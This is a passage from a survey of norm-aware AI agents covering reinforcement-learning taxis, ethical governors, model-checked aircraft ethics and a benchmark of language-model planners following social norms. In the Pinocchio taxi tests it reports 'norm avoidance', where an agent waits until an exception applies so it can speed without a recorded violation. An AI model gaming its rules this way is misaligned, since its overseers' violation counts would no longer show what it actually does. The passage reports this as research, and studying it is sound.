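A reinforcement learning agent can manage without knowing the probabilities. It tries actions, receives rewards and estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent updates its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The number α determines how far the new experience shifts the old estimate. Nothing in this update rule represents a norm.

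In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues introduced a *normative supervisor* to add norms to such an agent. The supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, the logic of rules with exceptions described earlier, and a theorem prover draws the conclusions. In one design, the supervisor filters the options so that the learner chooses only among actions it classifies as legal. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects that an action may be legal now but make a later violation unavoidable. If no legal action is available, the learner must take an illegal one without having learned which would be least bad.

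*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead uses the supervisor's conclusions during training to decide when to punish the learner. The learner treats avoiding violations and doing its task as separate objectives. Neufeld reports that this works with several ways of combining the objectives, whatever the size of the punishment. For example, if the learner first selects the actions with the least expected punishment and only then compares their rewards, doubling every punishment doesn't change the first selection.

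Neufeld also uses a different logic from Kasenberg and Scheutz. In a doctoral dissertation, Neufeld argues that linear temporal logic is too limited for much normative reasoning, though it can express the constraints that follow from some sets of norms.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's pipeline combines a learner of this kind with a debate about exceptions to norms. It has a learning architecture called π-NoCCHIO, an algorithm called ARIA that finds the exceptions, and remedies for agents that exploit them. Pinocchio stands for an agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket stands for its conscience.

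π-NoCCHIO includes a judge, in which an "avatar" represents the views of each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police. After each of the agent's actions, the judge takes these steps for every norm:

1. It turns the new state into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road".
2. Each avatar uses these facts to put forward arguments for or against applying the norm.
3. The judge combines the arguments into a graph that shows which ones attack which. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can settle the matter.
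4. It accepts every argument that nobody attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on.
5. If the norm survives and the agent has not complied, the judge reports a violation.

For example, a taxi stops on the road despite a ban. The company's avatar argues that taxis may stop there, which defeats the ban. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby. This defeats the company's argument and restores the ban, so the judge reports a violation.

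The agent learns two sets of values, one for reward and one for violations. In one example, a taxi's goal is to pick up a customer near a parking space, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent keeps the two actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the more rewarding one, driving at 50 km/h. A more flexible version also considers actions whose expected violations exceed the minimum by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, it would accept a 20% risk of one violation for a higher reward.

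Alcaraz trained both versions for two million steps in a small grid world. The taxi must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, though the last two norms have exceptions. It earns points for delivering a passenger and usually loses some as time passes.

| Test | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The agent learned to avoid violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 |
| B | Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger | The agent scored the maximum of 140.5 with no violations |
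| C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The agent learned to obey the operator |
| D | A shortcut crosses one square of pavement | The strict agent avoided it; the tolerant one took it and earned more, with one violation |

In test B, the agent waited until evening to collect its passenger, because a taxi is allowed to speed if it is running late with a passenger in the evening. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent breaks no rule but arranges for an exception to apply, much as Shams and colleagues' earthquake team could avoid a ban by not checking for shocks. A violation count cannot discourage this behaviour because it records only broken rules.

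An agent can trigger an exception without exploiting it. Alcaraz therefore tests remedies in small decision processes that differ in whether the agent itself brings about the exception, whether it could reach its goal with full compliance, and whether pursuing a second goal would trigger the exception anyway.

The taxi tests show that the parts work together, but they compare only two versions of the same architecture and include neither Neufeld's agent nor one with ordinary penalties. The taxi's moves also have fixed effects, so the tests provide little evidence of how the agent would handle uncertain outcomes. Speed seems less of a concern, since training took about ten minutes and finding the accepted arguments in a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds.

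Writing the avatars takes expertise that ordinary users lack. ARIA is meant to reduce this work. It uses data about people's behaviour to learn when they treat a known norm as inapplicable, and presents the result as a graph of arguments. The method in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* learns the obligations themselves from expert demonstrations. The agent is then forced to take the actions it has learned are obligatory, which leaves it with much less to learn. Alcaraz objects that this method assumes the demonstrators obey the norms, and that it can treat a merely convenient action as obligatory. For example, people going to the tenth floor usually take the lift, but nobody obliges them to. ARIA could make a similar error, since a common violation can look like an accepted exception in its data.

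### Penalties or filters?

A designer can discourage violations with a penalty in the reward, record them in a separate score as π-NoCCHIO does, or filter out forbidden actions.

| | Penalty in the reward | Separate violation score | Filter on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it guarantee compliance? | No, a large reward can outweigh the penalty | No, but reward cannot outweigh violations in the strict version | Yes, while a legal action exists and the rules and facts are correct |
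| Can it explain a violation? | Poorly, because one number mixes task and norms | Partly, from the two scores and the judge's arguments | Yes, the logic shows which norm forbids the action |
| What if no compliant action exists? | The agent takes the best total | The agent takes the fewest expected violations | The filter has nothing to offer |

The taxi example shows why a penalty is unreliable. Stopping on the road earns 40 more than the best legal action, so the taxi would still stop under a penalty of 30 but drive on under a penalty of 50. A large enough tip from a customer would outweigh even the higher penalty. A separate score removes this problem, although the agent can still violate norms if its estimates are wrong. The agent also has to commit violations during training to learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. A filter can block forbidden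 actions from the start.

Separate scores also help an investigator after an accident. If every available action had a high violation score, the agent had found no way to comply. If the chosen action scored close to zero, the agent had misjudged it. Alcaraz proposes removing the avatars after training to protect the stakeholders' private information, and reconnecting them after an accident to reconstruct which norms applied. Without them, the deployed agent has only its learned scores and must retrain to take on a new norm.

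A filter needs a fallback for when every action is forbidden. Even standing still may be a violation, as it is for the taxi on the road. A designer could filter out the most serious violations whenever possible and rank the remaining actions by a violation score that weights serious norms more heavily. π-NoCCHIO's judge can already return a weight instead of counting every violation as one.

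## Can an agent break a norm for ethical reasons?

The agents in earlier sections mostly break a norm because another norm outranks it or because complying would set them back too much. People also break rules because following them would be wrong. For example, a pilot will ignore the rules of the air to save a life. PAVE's legitimacy test leaves that judgment to a language model. Other designers give the agent an explicit ranking of harms or principles, so that people can inspect its reasoning and sometimes prove how it will choose.

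### Norms, values and ethical principles

A norm comes from an authority, such as an aviation regulator. A value is something the agent or its owner cares about, such as people's safety or the condition of an aircraft. An ethical principle is a way of judging acts, such as "choose the act whose worst effect is least serious".

Suppose a delivery drone is losing power and can reach three places.

| Landing place | Inside its permitted airspace? | Drone | People |
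|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded square | Yes | Damaged | In serious danger |
| Quiet road | No | Survives | At some risk |
| Lake | No | Lost | Safe |

The airspace norm favours the square. An owner who values the drone above all would choose the road. The principle favours the lake if harm to people counts as the most serious effect.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In some of the work below, "ethical principles" means harms to avoid, such as injuring people. An earlier name for them, "ethical concerns", is clearer.

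### Choosing the least bad plan

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster designed a BDI agent that flies an uncrewed aircraft and ranks ethical concerns by severity, and their main article appeared in 2016. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the prototype, which they wrote in a language called Ethan.

The agent normally uses its stored plans, which its designers assume to be ethical. If no stored plan applies, or if one has failed, it does the following:

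1. It sends its goal and the relevant ethical concerns to an outside planner.
2. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might breach.
3. The agent compares the most serious breach in each plan and chooses the plan where this is least serious. If plans tie, it compares their remaining breaches.
4. If the chosen plan fails, the agent discards it and tries the next best.

Dennis and colleagues developed three emergency scenarios with a former air force navigator and a private pilot. In the table, higher numbers mean more serious breaches.

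| Emergency | Options and the ranks of their breaches | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left, into the runway lights: 2, 1<br>Right, towards a worker: 3, 1<br>Straight on, towards a crewed aircraft: 4 | Left |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on | Turn left: 2<br>Return to base: 4<br>Emergency landing: 4, 3, 2 | Turn left |
| Fuel runs low | Field with power lines: 4, 3, 2, 1<br>Field with people: 5, 2<br>Empty public road: 4, 2 | Road |

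In the head-on case, the rules of the air require a right turn. The agent turns right, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the agent breaks the rule and turns left. When the other aircraft follows again, the agent returns to base, although this risks a collision.

The turn-right rule is one of the ranked concerns, at rank 2, so the agent breaks it only when every remaining plan that respects it risks something at least as serious. The ranking also gives the agent a least bad option whenever the planner returns any plan, whereas the hard constraint in traffic planning can leave an agent with no option.

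But the ranks don't reflect how likely or how large a harm is. This rule treats a tiny risk of hitting one person as worse than the certain destruction of a power line.

### What the model checker proved

Model checking explores every possible run of a model of a program and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the head-on case. They let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so the checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. For each of the four concerns, the checker confirmed that if the chosen plan breaches that concern, every untried alternative breaches one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

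These statements do not show that the agent always chooses the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four statements would still hold, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft and the statements do not cover the landing's additional breaches. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same sort can cover such cases.

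The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- **The labels are correct.** The prototype had no real planner, and the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each emergency.
- **The designer knows every context.** The agent is in exactly one context at a time, such as take-off or landing, and each context has its own ranking.
- **The ranking is right.** The checker tests whether the agent follows the ranking, not whether it should.

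The printed program for the brake failure illustrates the last assumption. It lists the ranks in reverse, with damage to the agent's own aircraft as the most serious breach. An agent that applied the selection rule to those numbers would continue towards the crewed aircraft, and a check based on the same numbers would not detect the error.

One safeguard is to decide on the right answer for a specific scenario before running the check. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how the 2016 team did this for an emergency landing. The team gave the aircraft every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for example, that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

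### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher also describe a reasonable-looking model that gave a terrible result in Juno, a system from Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues' *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. In the model, a smart home detects a fire at night and can turn on the lights, start an evacuation, or do both. The energy used by the lights counts as −1 and people's safety counts as +10, so doing both is worth 9.

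The home judged its options by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad effects. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People need light to find their way out, and having the lights on counted as a bad effect in the model, so the evacuation was impermissible.

The developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy use as a separate side effect of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself. This would not be enough in the simplified model they print, because double effect also requires an act to have a good intended effect. The only intended effects in the model are that the lights are on and that people leave, and neither has a positive value. The designer would also have to list people's safety as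 an intended effect.

Each line of the model looks sensible by itself, so the residents might well have approved it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that such approval cannot replace verification.

### Governors that veto and governors that act

An ethical governor is a separate component that checks the actions another system proposes. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Ronald Arkin's group with the first one, designed for autonomous weapons. Arkin's governor vetoes any use of force that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.

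Dennis and Fisher propose dividing a governor's work between several "evidential reasoners", which each assess one ethical feature of the options, such as safety or privacy, and an "arbiter", which compares the results. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) implements this design with reusable evidential reasoner, arbiter and execution agents for the Jason language. One of its case studies uses utilitarian reasoning, which adds up good and bad consequences, and the other uses deontic logic.

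In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a governor that can propose actions as well as veto them. A veto alone cannot make a robot rescue someone. About once a second, the governor simulates the outcome of each task the robot is considering. If every task would leave a human too close to danger, it adds, as options, three points where the robot could intercept the human. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program then compares all the tasks, and a recorder logs its reasoning.

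Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test ethical code: a robot must protect humans, obey them unless this endangers a human, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty. They do not recommend these laws for real robots. The laws do not determine, for example, whom to save when two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

The experiments used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained one dangerous object and one safe one.

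| "Human" walks towards | Robot's original goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dangerous object, on its own initiative | Went to the safe object |
| Nothing | Dangerous object, by order | Obeyed |
| Dangerous object | Safe object, on its own initiative | Intercepted the "human" at some risk to itself, then went to the safe object |
| Dangerous object | Dangerous object, by order | Intercepted the "human" first, then obeyed |

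In the last row, the robot sets aside an order as long as obeying it would let someone come to harm. A fifth experiment added a preference for interception points where the robot would arrive early and wait. The robot then waited on the "human's" path instead of approaching from the side, but it met the "human" closer to the danger.

Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each experiment, so they give no success rate. The "human" walked at about 2 centimetres a second, half the robot's speed. Four cameras around the arena supplied all the positions, so the experiments did not test the robot's own perception.

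They also model-checked the decision program. With two tasks to compare, checking each property took 43 to 52 seconds and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then assumed that if task A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. With this assumption, checking each property took 64 to 76 hours and covered 1,708,076 states.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for model checking, but in the rescues the robot compared five: the two objects and the three interception points. The result probably extends to five tasks, because the program compares them in pairs, but the model checking did not cover that case. The formula printed for the first law also needs correcting because, as the paper defines its symbols, it requires that the chosen task *not* be better for the human than the alternative.

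### Desirable, possible, moral and right

The aircraft and the robot judge only their own options. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a process that an agent can also apply to others. It sorts actions into four sets, which can overlap:

- **Desirable** actions satisfy one of the agent's desires.
- **Possible** actions are those it can carry out in the current situation.
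- **Moral** actions are those its moral rules approve, often because they support a value such as generosity.
- **Rightful** actions come out best under its ethical principles, which it ranks in order of preference.

Distinguishing what is moral from what is rightful allows for justified exceptions. For example, stealing is immoral, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple.

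In Cointe and colleagues' demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. Under his moral rules, generosity to the poor is good, and he believes that only Paul is poor.

| Action | Desirable | Possible | Moral | Rightful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steal from Prince John | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Court Marian | Yes | Yes | No | No |

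Robin's favourite principle calls for an action that is desirable, possible and moral, but there is none. His next principle puts moral actions ahead of merely desirable ones, so he gives to Paul.

Robin then sees Little John give money to Peter. He judges this unethical by his own beliefs, but ethical by Little John's, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin can thus distinguish bad morals from a factual mistake. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use such judgments to form an image of one another's ethical behaviour, which can guide their cooperation.

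However, the demonstration's test is too strict. It classifies another agent as unethical whenever that agent does something other than what Robin would consider best, so an agent that waited and harmed nobody would fail.

Another example from Cointe and colleagues shows how much an agent's decision depends on its ranking of principles. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A and threatens B. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

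| B's principles, most preferred first | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the doctrine of double effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoid anything a moral rule forbids | No | No | Yes |
| Do anything that a desire or moral rule supports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B refuses, which satisfies all three principles. But if B could not refuse, B would reveal where A is hiding under the same ranking, because telling the truth satisfies the top principle and lying does not. Few people would accept that result, and a designer who tested only the original case would miss it.

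### Whose ranking should the agent use?

In all these designs, someone outside the agent supplies the ranking. Dennis and colleagues say that their aircraft chooses its actions autonomously but does not choose its ethical policy. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about the policy, and logic alone cannot settle that disagreement.

A ranking can also be incomplete. If one context ranks property damage above noise and another ranks privacy above noise, an agent in both contexts at once cannot compare property damage with privacy. Dennis and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

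One approach is for the agent to choose among its plans according to the values of the person it serves. Stephen Cranefield and colleagues developed this method, called value-based plan selection, for BDI agents, and Winikoff and colleagues' valuings come from this work. The method suits choices that mainly affect the user. Where the drone lands also affects other people, so an owner who prizes the drone above everything else should not decide its landing site.

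An agent can also learn from experts. In GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher describe, ethicists judge which of two actions is better in particular cases, and the system infers a general principle from their answers. Unlike the aircraft's ranks, this principle can take account of the size of a difference. For example, it might allow a large loss of privacy to avoid a small risk to a patient. In one study with a simulated care robot, the principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict. Disagreement among the ethicists would remain a problem.

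Jiminy is one of the architectures behind the Pinocchio pipeline. As Alcaraz describes it, the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement may each contribute norms and arguments. Jiminy works out which actions the agent may take in the current context, and it also handles dilemmas in which every action breaks some norm.

As in Alcaraz's design, someone still has to rank the parties when their arguments attack each other. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) adds weights to the reasoning, which raises the same question of who should set them.

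A related framework called AJAR evaluates a learning agent's behaviour against moral values. It converts the evaluation into a number and combines it with the reward for the agent's task, so it has the same weakness as any penalty in the reward.

Recent work extends verification but still requires a ranking. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking ethical requirements throughout an AI system's development, a process it calls "raising". Designers can configure the priorities that resolve conflicts, and the system explains how it resolved each one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents ethical decisions about risk as fuzzy Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions that allow for degrees. It also reports an earlier proposal for an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Such a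 test could reveal a bad ranking, but only in the dilemmas it includes.

### Missing labels and mistaken beliefs

An unrecorded breach leaves a gap in the aircraft's information and also makes the plan look better. If the planner does not notice people crossing the supposedly empty road, the road keeps its ranks of 4 and 2 and is still preferred to the field with people. A plan with no labels is preferred to every labelled plan, so the agent would favour whichever plan the planner had examined least carefully.

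If a designer required the planner to label every harm that it cannot rule out, nearly all plans would carry the most serious label, because almost any landing might hurt somebody and the ranks ignore probability. The ranking works best when the planner can clearly identify which harms are realistic.

A proof about an agent's choices also takes its beliefs as given. Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world, a proof can show only that a robot acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the right thing. Their robot assumes that a person walks straight towards some object and that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous. It would therefore get in the way of a firefighter walking towards a fire, even though its reasoning would still pass every check.

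The robot could sometimes ask before it acts. In an example from Dennis and Fisher, a home-support robot makes sure its owner knows the dangers of smoking and then lets the owner smoke. This respects the owner's freedom, but it takes time that a robot may not have when someone is walking into danger.

Designers can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that generates both the model checker's environment and a run-time monitor from the same written assumptions. If the world doesn't match those assumptions, the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies. The designer still has to decide what the robot should do next, and stopping may let someone come to harm.

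## How well have these designs worked in practice?

Most norm-aware agents have run only on small examples that their own designers wrote. The table sorts 22 designs, 21 from earlier sections and one introduced here, by the strongest evidence their designers report.

| Strongest evidence | Designs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | BOID, BOID*, NoA, N-2APL, NBDI, ν-BDI, goal-plan trees, Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, Cointe and colleagues' ethical judgment, Kasenberg and Scheutz's cleaning robot | 10 |
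| Measured tests of speed or success | n-BDI, π-NoCCHIO, the Ethan aircraft, the rule-following robot arm, the bomb-clearing agent, the traffic planner with penalties, the robot governor | 7 |
| Social simulations | EMIL-A, Lopez y Lopez's societies, Argente and colleagues' emotional agents, PAVE | 4 |
| Prototypes with users | Assistants for mission planning | 1 |
| Deployed systems | None | 0 |

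A literature search found no published account of any of the 22 designs being deployed. Some may have been, since companies do not always publish what they build.

A worked example can show that a design can produce a behaviour, but not how reliably. Some of the examples do not show even that, because the printed rules for BOID's conference trip and the printed algorithm for NBDI's rescue give different results from those their designers report. This suggests that nobody ran them in that form.

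### Assistants for mission planners

The only one of these designs that people have used gives advice to human planners. *Agent Support for Policy-driven Collaborative Mission Planning* (Sycara, Norman and colleagues, 2010) describes the design, which was developed for coalitions that form quickly after a military or humanitarian crisis. The planners have had little or no training together, and each has to follow their home organisation's policies, which the others may not have seen. Two of the researchers, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman, had earlier designed NoA.

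In the team's 2008 test scenario, one person plans the evacuation of injured civilians for an aid agency, while another plans military operations in the same region. The aid planner has 10 policies to follow and the military planner has 16, and they get 20 minutes to study them. Some policies interact, so if both planners send vehicles along the main highway at the same time, at least one breaks a policy. They have to negotiate, but the military planner may not reveal classified intelligence, even if it would explain why one route is better.

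A software agent reads the messages that the planners exchange. It can act as a censor or a critic. The censor, a form of regimentation, deletes any part of a message that violates a policy. The critic holds the message back, tells the sender about the violation, and lets the sender decide how to fix it.

Sycara and colleagues report that their agents eased the planners' mental load by advising them on policies and catching possible violations. Sensoy, Masato and colleagues (2010) ran further experiments with human subjects, comparing agent support with transparent enforcement of the policies and with no help (*Agent Support for Policy-Driven Mission Planning Under Constraints*). Kollingbaum, Giampapa and colleagues present a case study of the same kind of planning in *Policy-driven Planning in Coalitions*.

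This work supports the claim that a program with explicit norms can notice violations that busy people might miss. It does not test whether an agent can decide well when to break a norm, because the people made the plans.

The scenario also points to obstacles in real use. A single agent that held every partner's policies could work out the conflicts in advance, but the researchers did not expect two organisations to merge their policy databases. Comparing policies also misses conflicts that depend on the meaning of a word. For example, two partners may both have a duty to minimise environmental damage but disagree about what counts as minimal.

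### What social modellers chose

Social scientists could use norm-aware agents to simulate people, who follow some rules and break others, but most of their simulations use much simpler agents. Adam and Gaudou, in *BDI agents in social simulations*, describe two competing maxims behind this choice. Modellers who follow "Keep It Simple, Stupid" use few parameters and simple behaviour so that they can understand a surprising result. Those who follow "Keep It Descriptive, Stupid" start with a model rich enough for the subject and simplify it later if they can.

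The right agent design depends on the question being studied. Adam and Gaudou describe one model that treats people escaping from a smoke-filled room as particles pushed by forces, which is enough to study dangerous crowding. Another model they describe simulates an evacuation during a bomb attack. It uses BDI agents with emotions and bases their behaviour on that of a person in a virtual-reality laboratory.

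Adam and Gaudou recommend BDI agents for many social simulations because beliefs, desires and intentions match the way people explain their own actions. Experts who don't program can therefore help build and check the model. But Adam and Gaudou acknowledge that BDI agents are complex and heavy, and that modellers often lack the methods and tools to add them to a simulation.

Even modellers who want to include obligations may choose an architecture that wasn't built for norms. In one simulation of group survival, agents have to contribute food to a common store and can be punished if they refuse. The simulation uses CLARION, a general model of human cognition.

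Modellers had few implementations of the norm-aware architectures to build on. As of 2014, BOID had no stand-alone implementation. Nobody appears to have implemented BRIDGE, a related architecture for modelling how people from different cultures respond to policies. Kollingbaum had implemented NoA for a doctoral dissertation but had applied it only to simple tasks such as moving boxes.

EMIL-A was the main exception. Besides the simulated market for web services, researchers used it to model discussions between a bank and a group of borrowers, and people from different cultures waiting in queues. But neither EMIL-A nor NoA represents emotions, so a modeller studying how fear affects compliance would have to add them.

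A simulation of the COVID-19 crisis shows the drawbacks of having no general way to represent norms. According to Winikoff and colleagues, its agents have only a rudimentary way of following or violating norms, and the simulation needs redesigning for each new norm. This seriously limits its use for studying a pandemic, when governments change the rules repeatedly and some people break a lockdown because they feel they have to see their family. Winikoff and colleagues suggest using the simulation as a larger test of goal-plan trees, which keep each norm in its own set of plans, but they have not yet done so.

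### BDI agents without explicit norms

Ordinary BDI agents have come much closer to everyday use. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport. Every arriving aircraft has its own agent, and other agents model the wind, check trajectories and work out the landing sequence. Up to 70 or 80 agents run at once, and the system gives directions to the human controllers who manage traffic flow.

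At the time, OASIS was in "parallel evaluation trials" and receiving live radar data. The paper is therefore evidence that the system was tested under realistic conditions, but not that the airport relied on it. Rao and Georgeff also list large applications of the same BDI software in space shuttle diagnosis, telephone network management, air-combat modelling and business processes. The shuttle system had 100 plans, more than 25 others for choosing among them, and over 1,000 facts.

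OASIS takes account of rules without representing them as norms. Its sequencing agent uses the desired separation between aircraft as an input, along with the wind and the available runways, and does not decide whether to respect that separation. Leaving out this decision makes sense where a single violation could cause a collision and the controllers can handle exceptions.

These applications show that BDI agents can do demanding work despite their complexity, and that designers can achieve a lot by building rules into plans and calculations. Rao and Georgeff measured how much easier BDI plans made it to change agents' behaviour. When air-combat modellers replaced pilots' rules written in Fortran with BDI plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. Explicit norms could bring a similar benefit when rules change, but so far only the commuting example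 supports this.

### Agents that enforce norms

A norm-aware system also needs someone to respond to violations. In many designs a central organisation does this. Yan and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical in large distributed systems, and that agents should supervise one another. They describe five capabilities that enforcement requires, shown in the table using ticket inspection as an example.

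| Capability | What the inspector does |
|---|---|
| Detector | Notices a passenger boarding |
| Evaluator | Checks for a ticket, looks at past decisions and their outcomes, and chooses a warning or a fine |
| Executor | Issues the warning or collects the fine |
| Controller | Watches whether the passenger buys a ticket next time |
| Legislator | Changes the norm or the fine if the sanctions are not working |

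Existing designs cover only part of this process. EMIL-A agents can detect violations and punish them. An n-BDI agent always rewards compliance and punishes violation, so it cannot excuse a violation because of the circumstances. AORTA, a module for normative reasoning, records a violation as a new belief, but another norm or plan has to supply the response. N-2APL writes the sanction into the norm, so a designer cannot state separately when the sanction should apply.

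Yan and colleagues' language, NPL(s), gives sanctions their own rules and conditions. In the earlier example of Alice's missed deadline, a sanction rule determines whether she owes a fine, and a separate norm requires Bob to apply it. To excuse illness as well as emergencies, the designer has to change only the sanction rule.

The researchers also built NPL(s) into a BDI agent and applied it to an automated production system. The setting is more industrial than most in the field, but the evidence is still a case study by the language's own designers.

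### Why so few people use these designs

Winikoff and colleagues point to the software as an obstacle to adoption. Six of the seven earlier approaches they compare do not work with an unmodified BDI platform, so a programmer who wants norms has to switch to a special version and keep it up to date. This is a deterrent, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because JaCaMo is one of the six and is still widely cited. BOID had a more basic problem, since modellers had no stand-alone version to try.

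BDI platforms also have few users. Developers who need many cooperating programs often choose event-driven systems or microservices instead of agent software. Goal-plan trees work with ordinary Jason, but that helps only programmers who already use Jason or a similar platform.

Many designs also require information that is hard to supply. NoA and the planners need a description of what each action does, and Winikoff and colleagues doubt that providing one is worth the effort. N-2APL needs a ranking of all goals and sanctions.

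N-2APL also relies on advance estimates of how long each plan will take, and a wrong estimate can lead an agent to drop a plan it had time to finish. In the earlier example, a reviewer spends four hours on an emergency, expects the conference review to take three more, and therefore drops the workshop review. If the conference review actually takes five hours, it ends at hour 9, an hour after its deadline. The reviewer then delivers neither review, although there was time to finish the one for the workshop.

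Developers would struggle to choose a design because the field has no shared benchmark. Designers test their agents on commuting, floods, taxis, bombs or fires, and a result in one setting is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in another. Reviewers also disagree about what the agents can do. Yan and colleagues write that NBDI agents select only desires that comply with their adopted norms, while Winikoff and colleagues write that NBDI agents can violate norms deliberately. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an NBDI agent first decides which norms to fulfil and then favours the desires that fit them. Shared test cases would settle such questions quickly.

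Developers can now write a rule in plain English in a language model's instructions, which is easier than using a norm-aware design and may be drawing people away from such designs. This does not explain the lack of deployments before about 2022, when most of the designs in the first table already existed.

Most of these explanations come from people who build norm-aware agents. Developers who considered such a design and rejected it would be a better source, but their reasons are largely missing from the literature.

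### Language-model planners and unstated norms

Planners based on language models usually have no separate component for norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three such planners follow social norms without one. The benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the planner receives a first-person view and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, and returns a sequence of actions. It can always reach the goal either by following a social norm, such as using the crosswalk, or by breaking it.

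The researchers ran every scene in three versions: one that didn't mention norms, one that named the norm's general category (such as traffic rules), and one that stated the specific rule. The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have more capable successors.

| Guidance | Complied with the norm | Complied and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
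| Category of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, usually by breaking the norm. They never washed a dish after using it or returned a shared object unless the prompt pointed to a norm. When given the specific rule, they complied in 42.7% of the dish scenes and 50.0% of the shared-object scenes.

The type of mistake also changed. The planners failed to recognise the relevant norm in 47.3% of trials without guidance, but in only 12.5% when they had the specific rule. Trials in which a planner sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%, nearly half of all failures. Even when told the norm, the planners still had trouble fitting it and the goal into one plan, a problem BDI designers have worked on since the 1990s.

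Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help, to find out why it missed norms.

| Help for Gemini 3 Pro | Complied with the norm |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large database | 24.5% |
| A cue that a small trained model wrote from the image | 50.2% |
| A person's description of the relevant objects, with no rule | 67.1% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% |

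The description helped almost as much as the rule, so the model had apparently learned many of these norms but failed to detect that they applied. The description may have made this too easy, because its writer had already picked out the objects that mattered. The poor result for retrieved norms is also uncertain, since nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant to the scene.

These results show that giving a planner the applicable rule makes it comply far more often, which is a reason to represent norms explicitly. They also suggest that a large library of norms is not enough. An agent such as ν-BDI activates a norm when its beliefs match the norm's conditions, but relies on something else to supply those beliefs. In NormAct, working out from an image which facts matter was a large part of the difficulty.

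Adding a rule to the planner's prompt still falls well short of a norm-aware design. The planner has no record of which norms are active and no procedure for weighing a sanction, and it broke the norm in 36.2% of trials even when given the exact rule. The benchmark cannot show whether any of those violations was deliberate. It also does not test justified violations, because the planner can reach its goal in every scene without breaking the norm.

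The norms are also not universal, and the scenes are short and synthetic. The scoring seems sounder. A language model judged the planners' wording in four of the tasks, and the automatic scores matched a person's in 238 of 240 sampled outputs.

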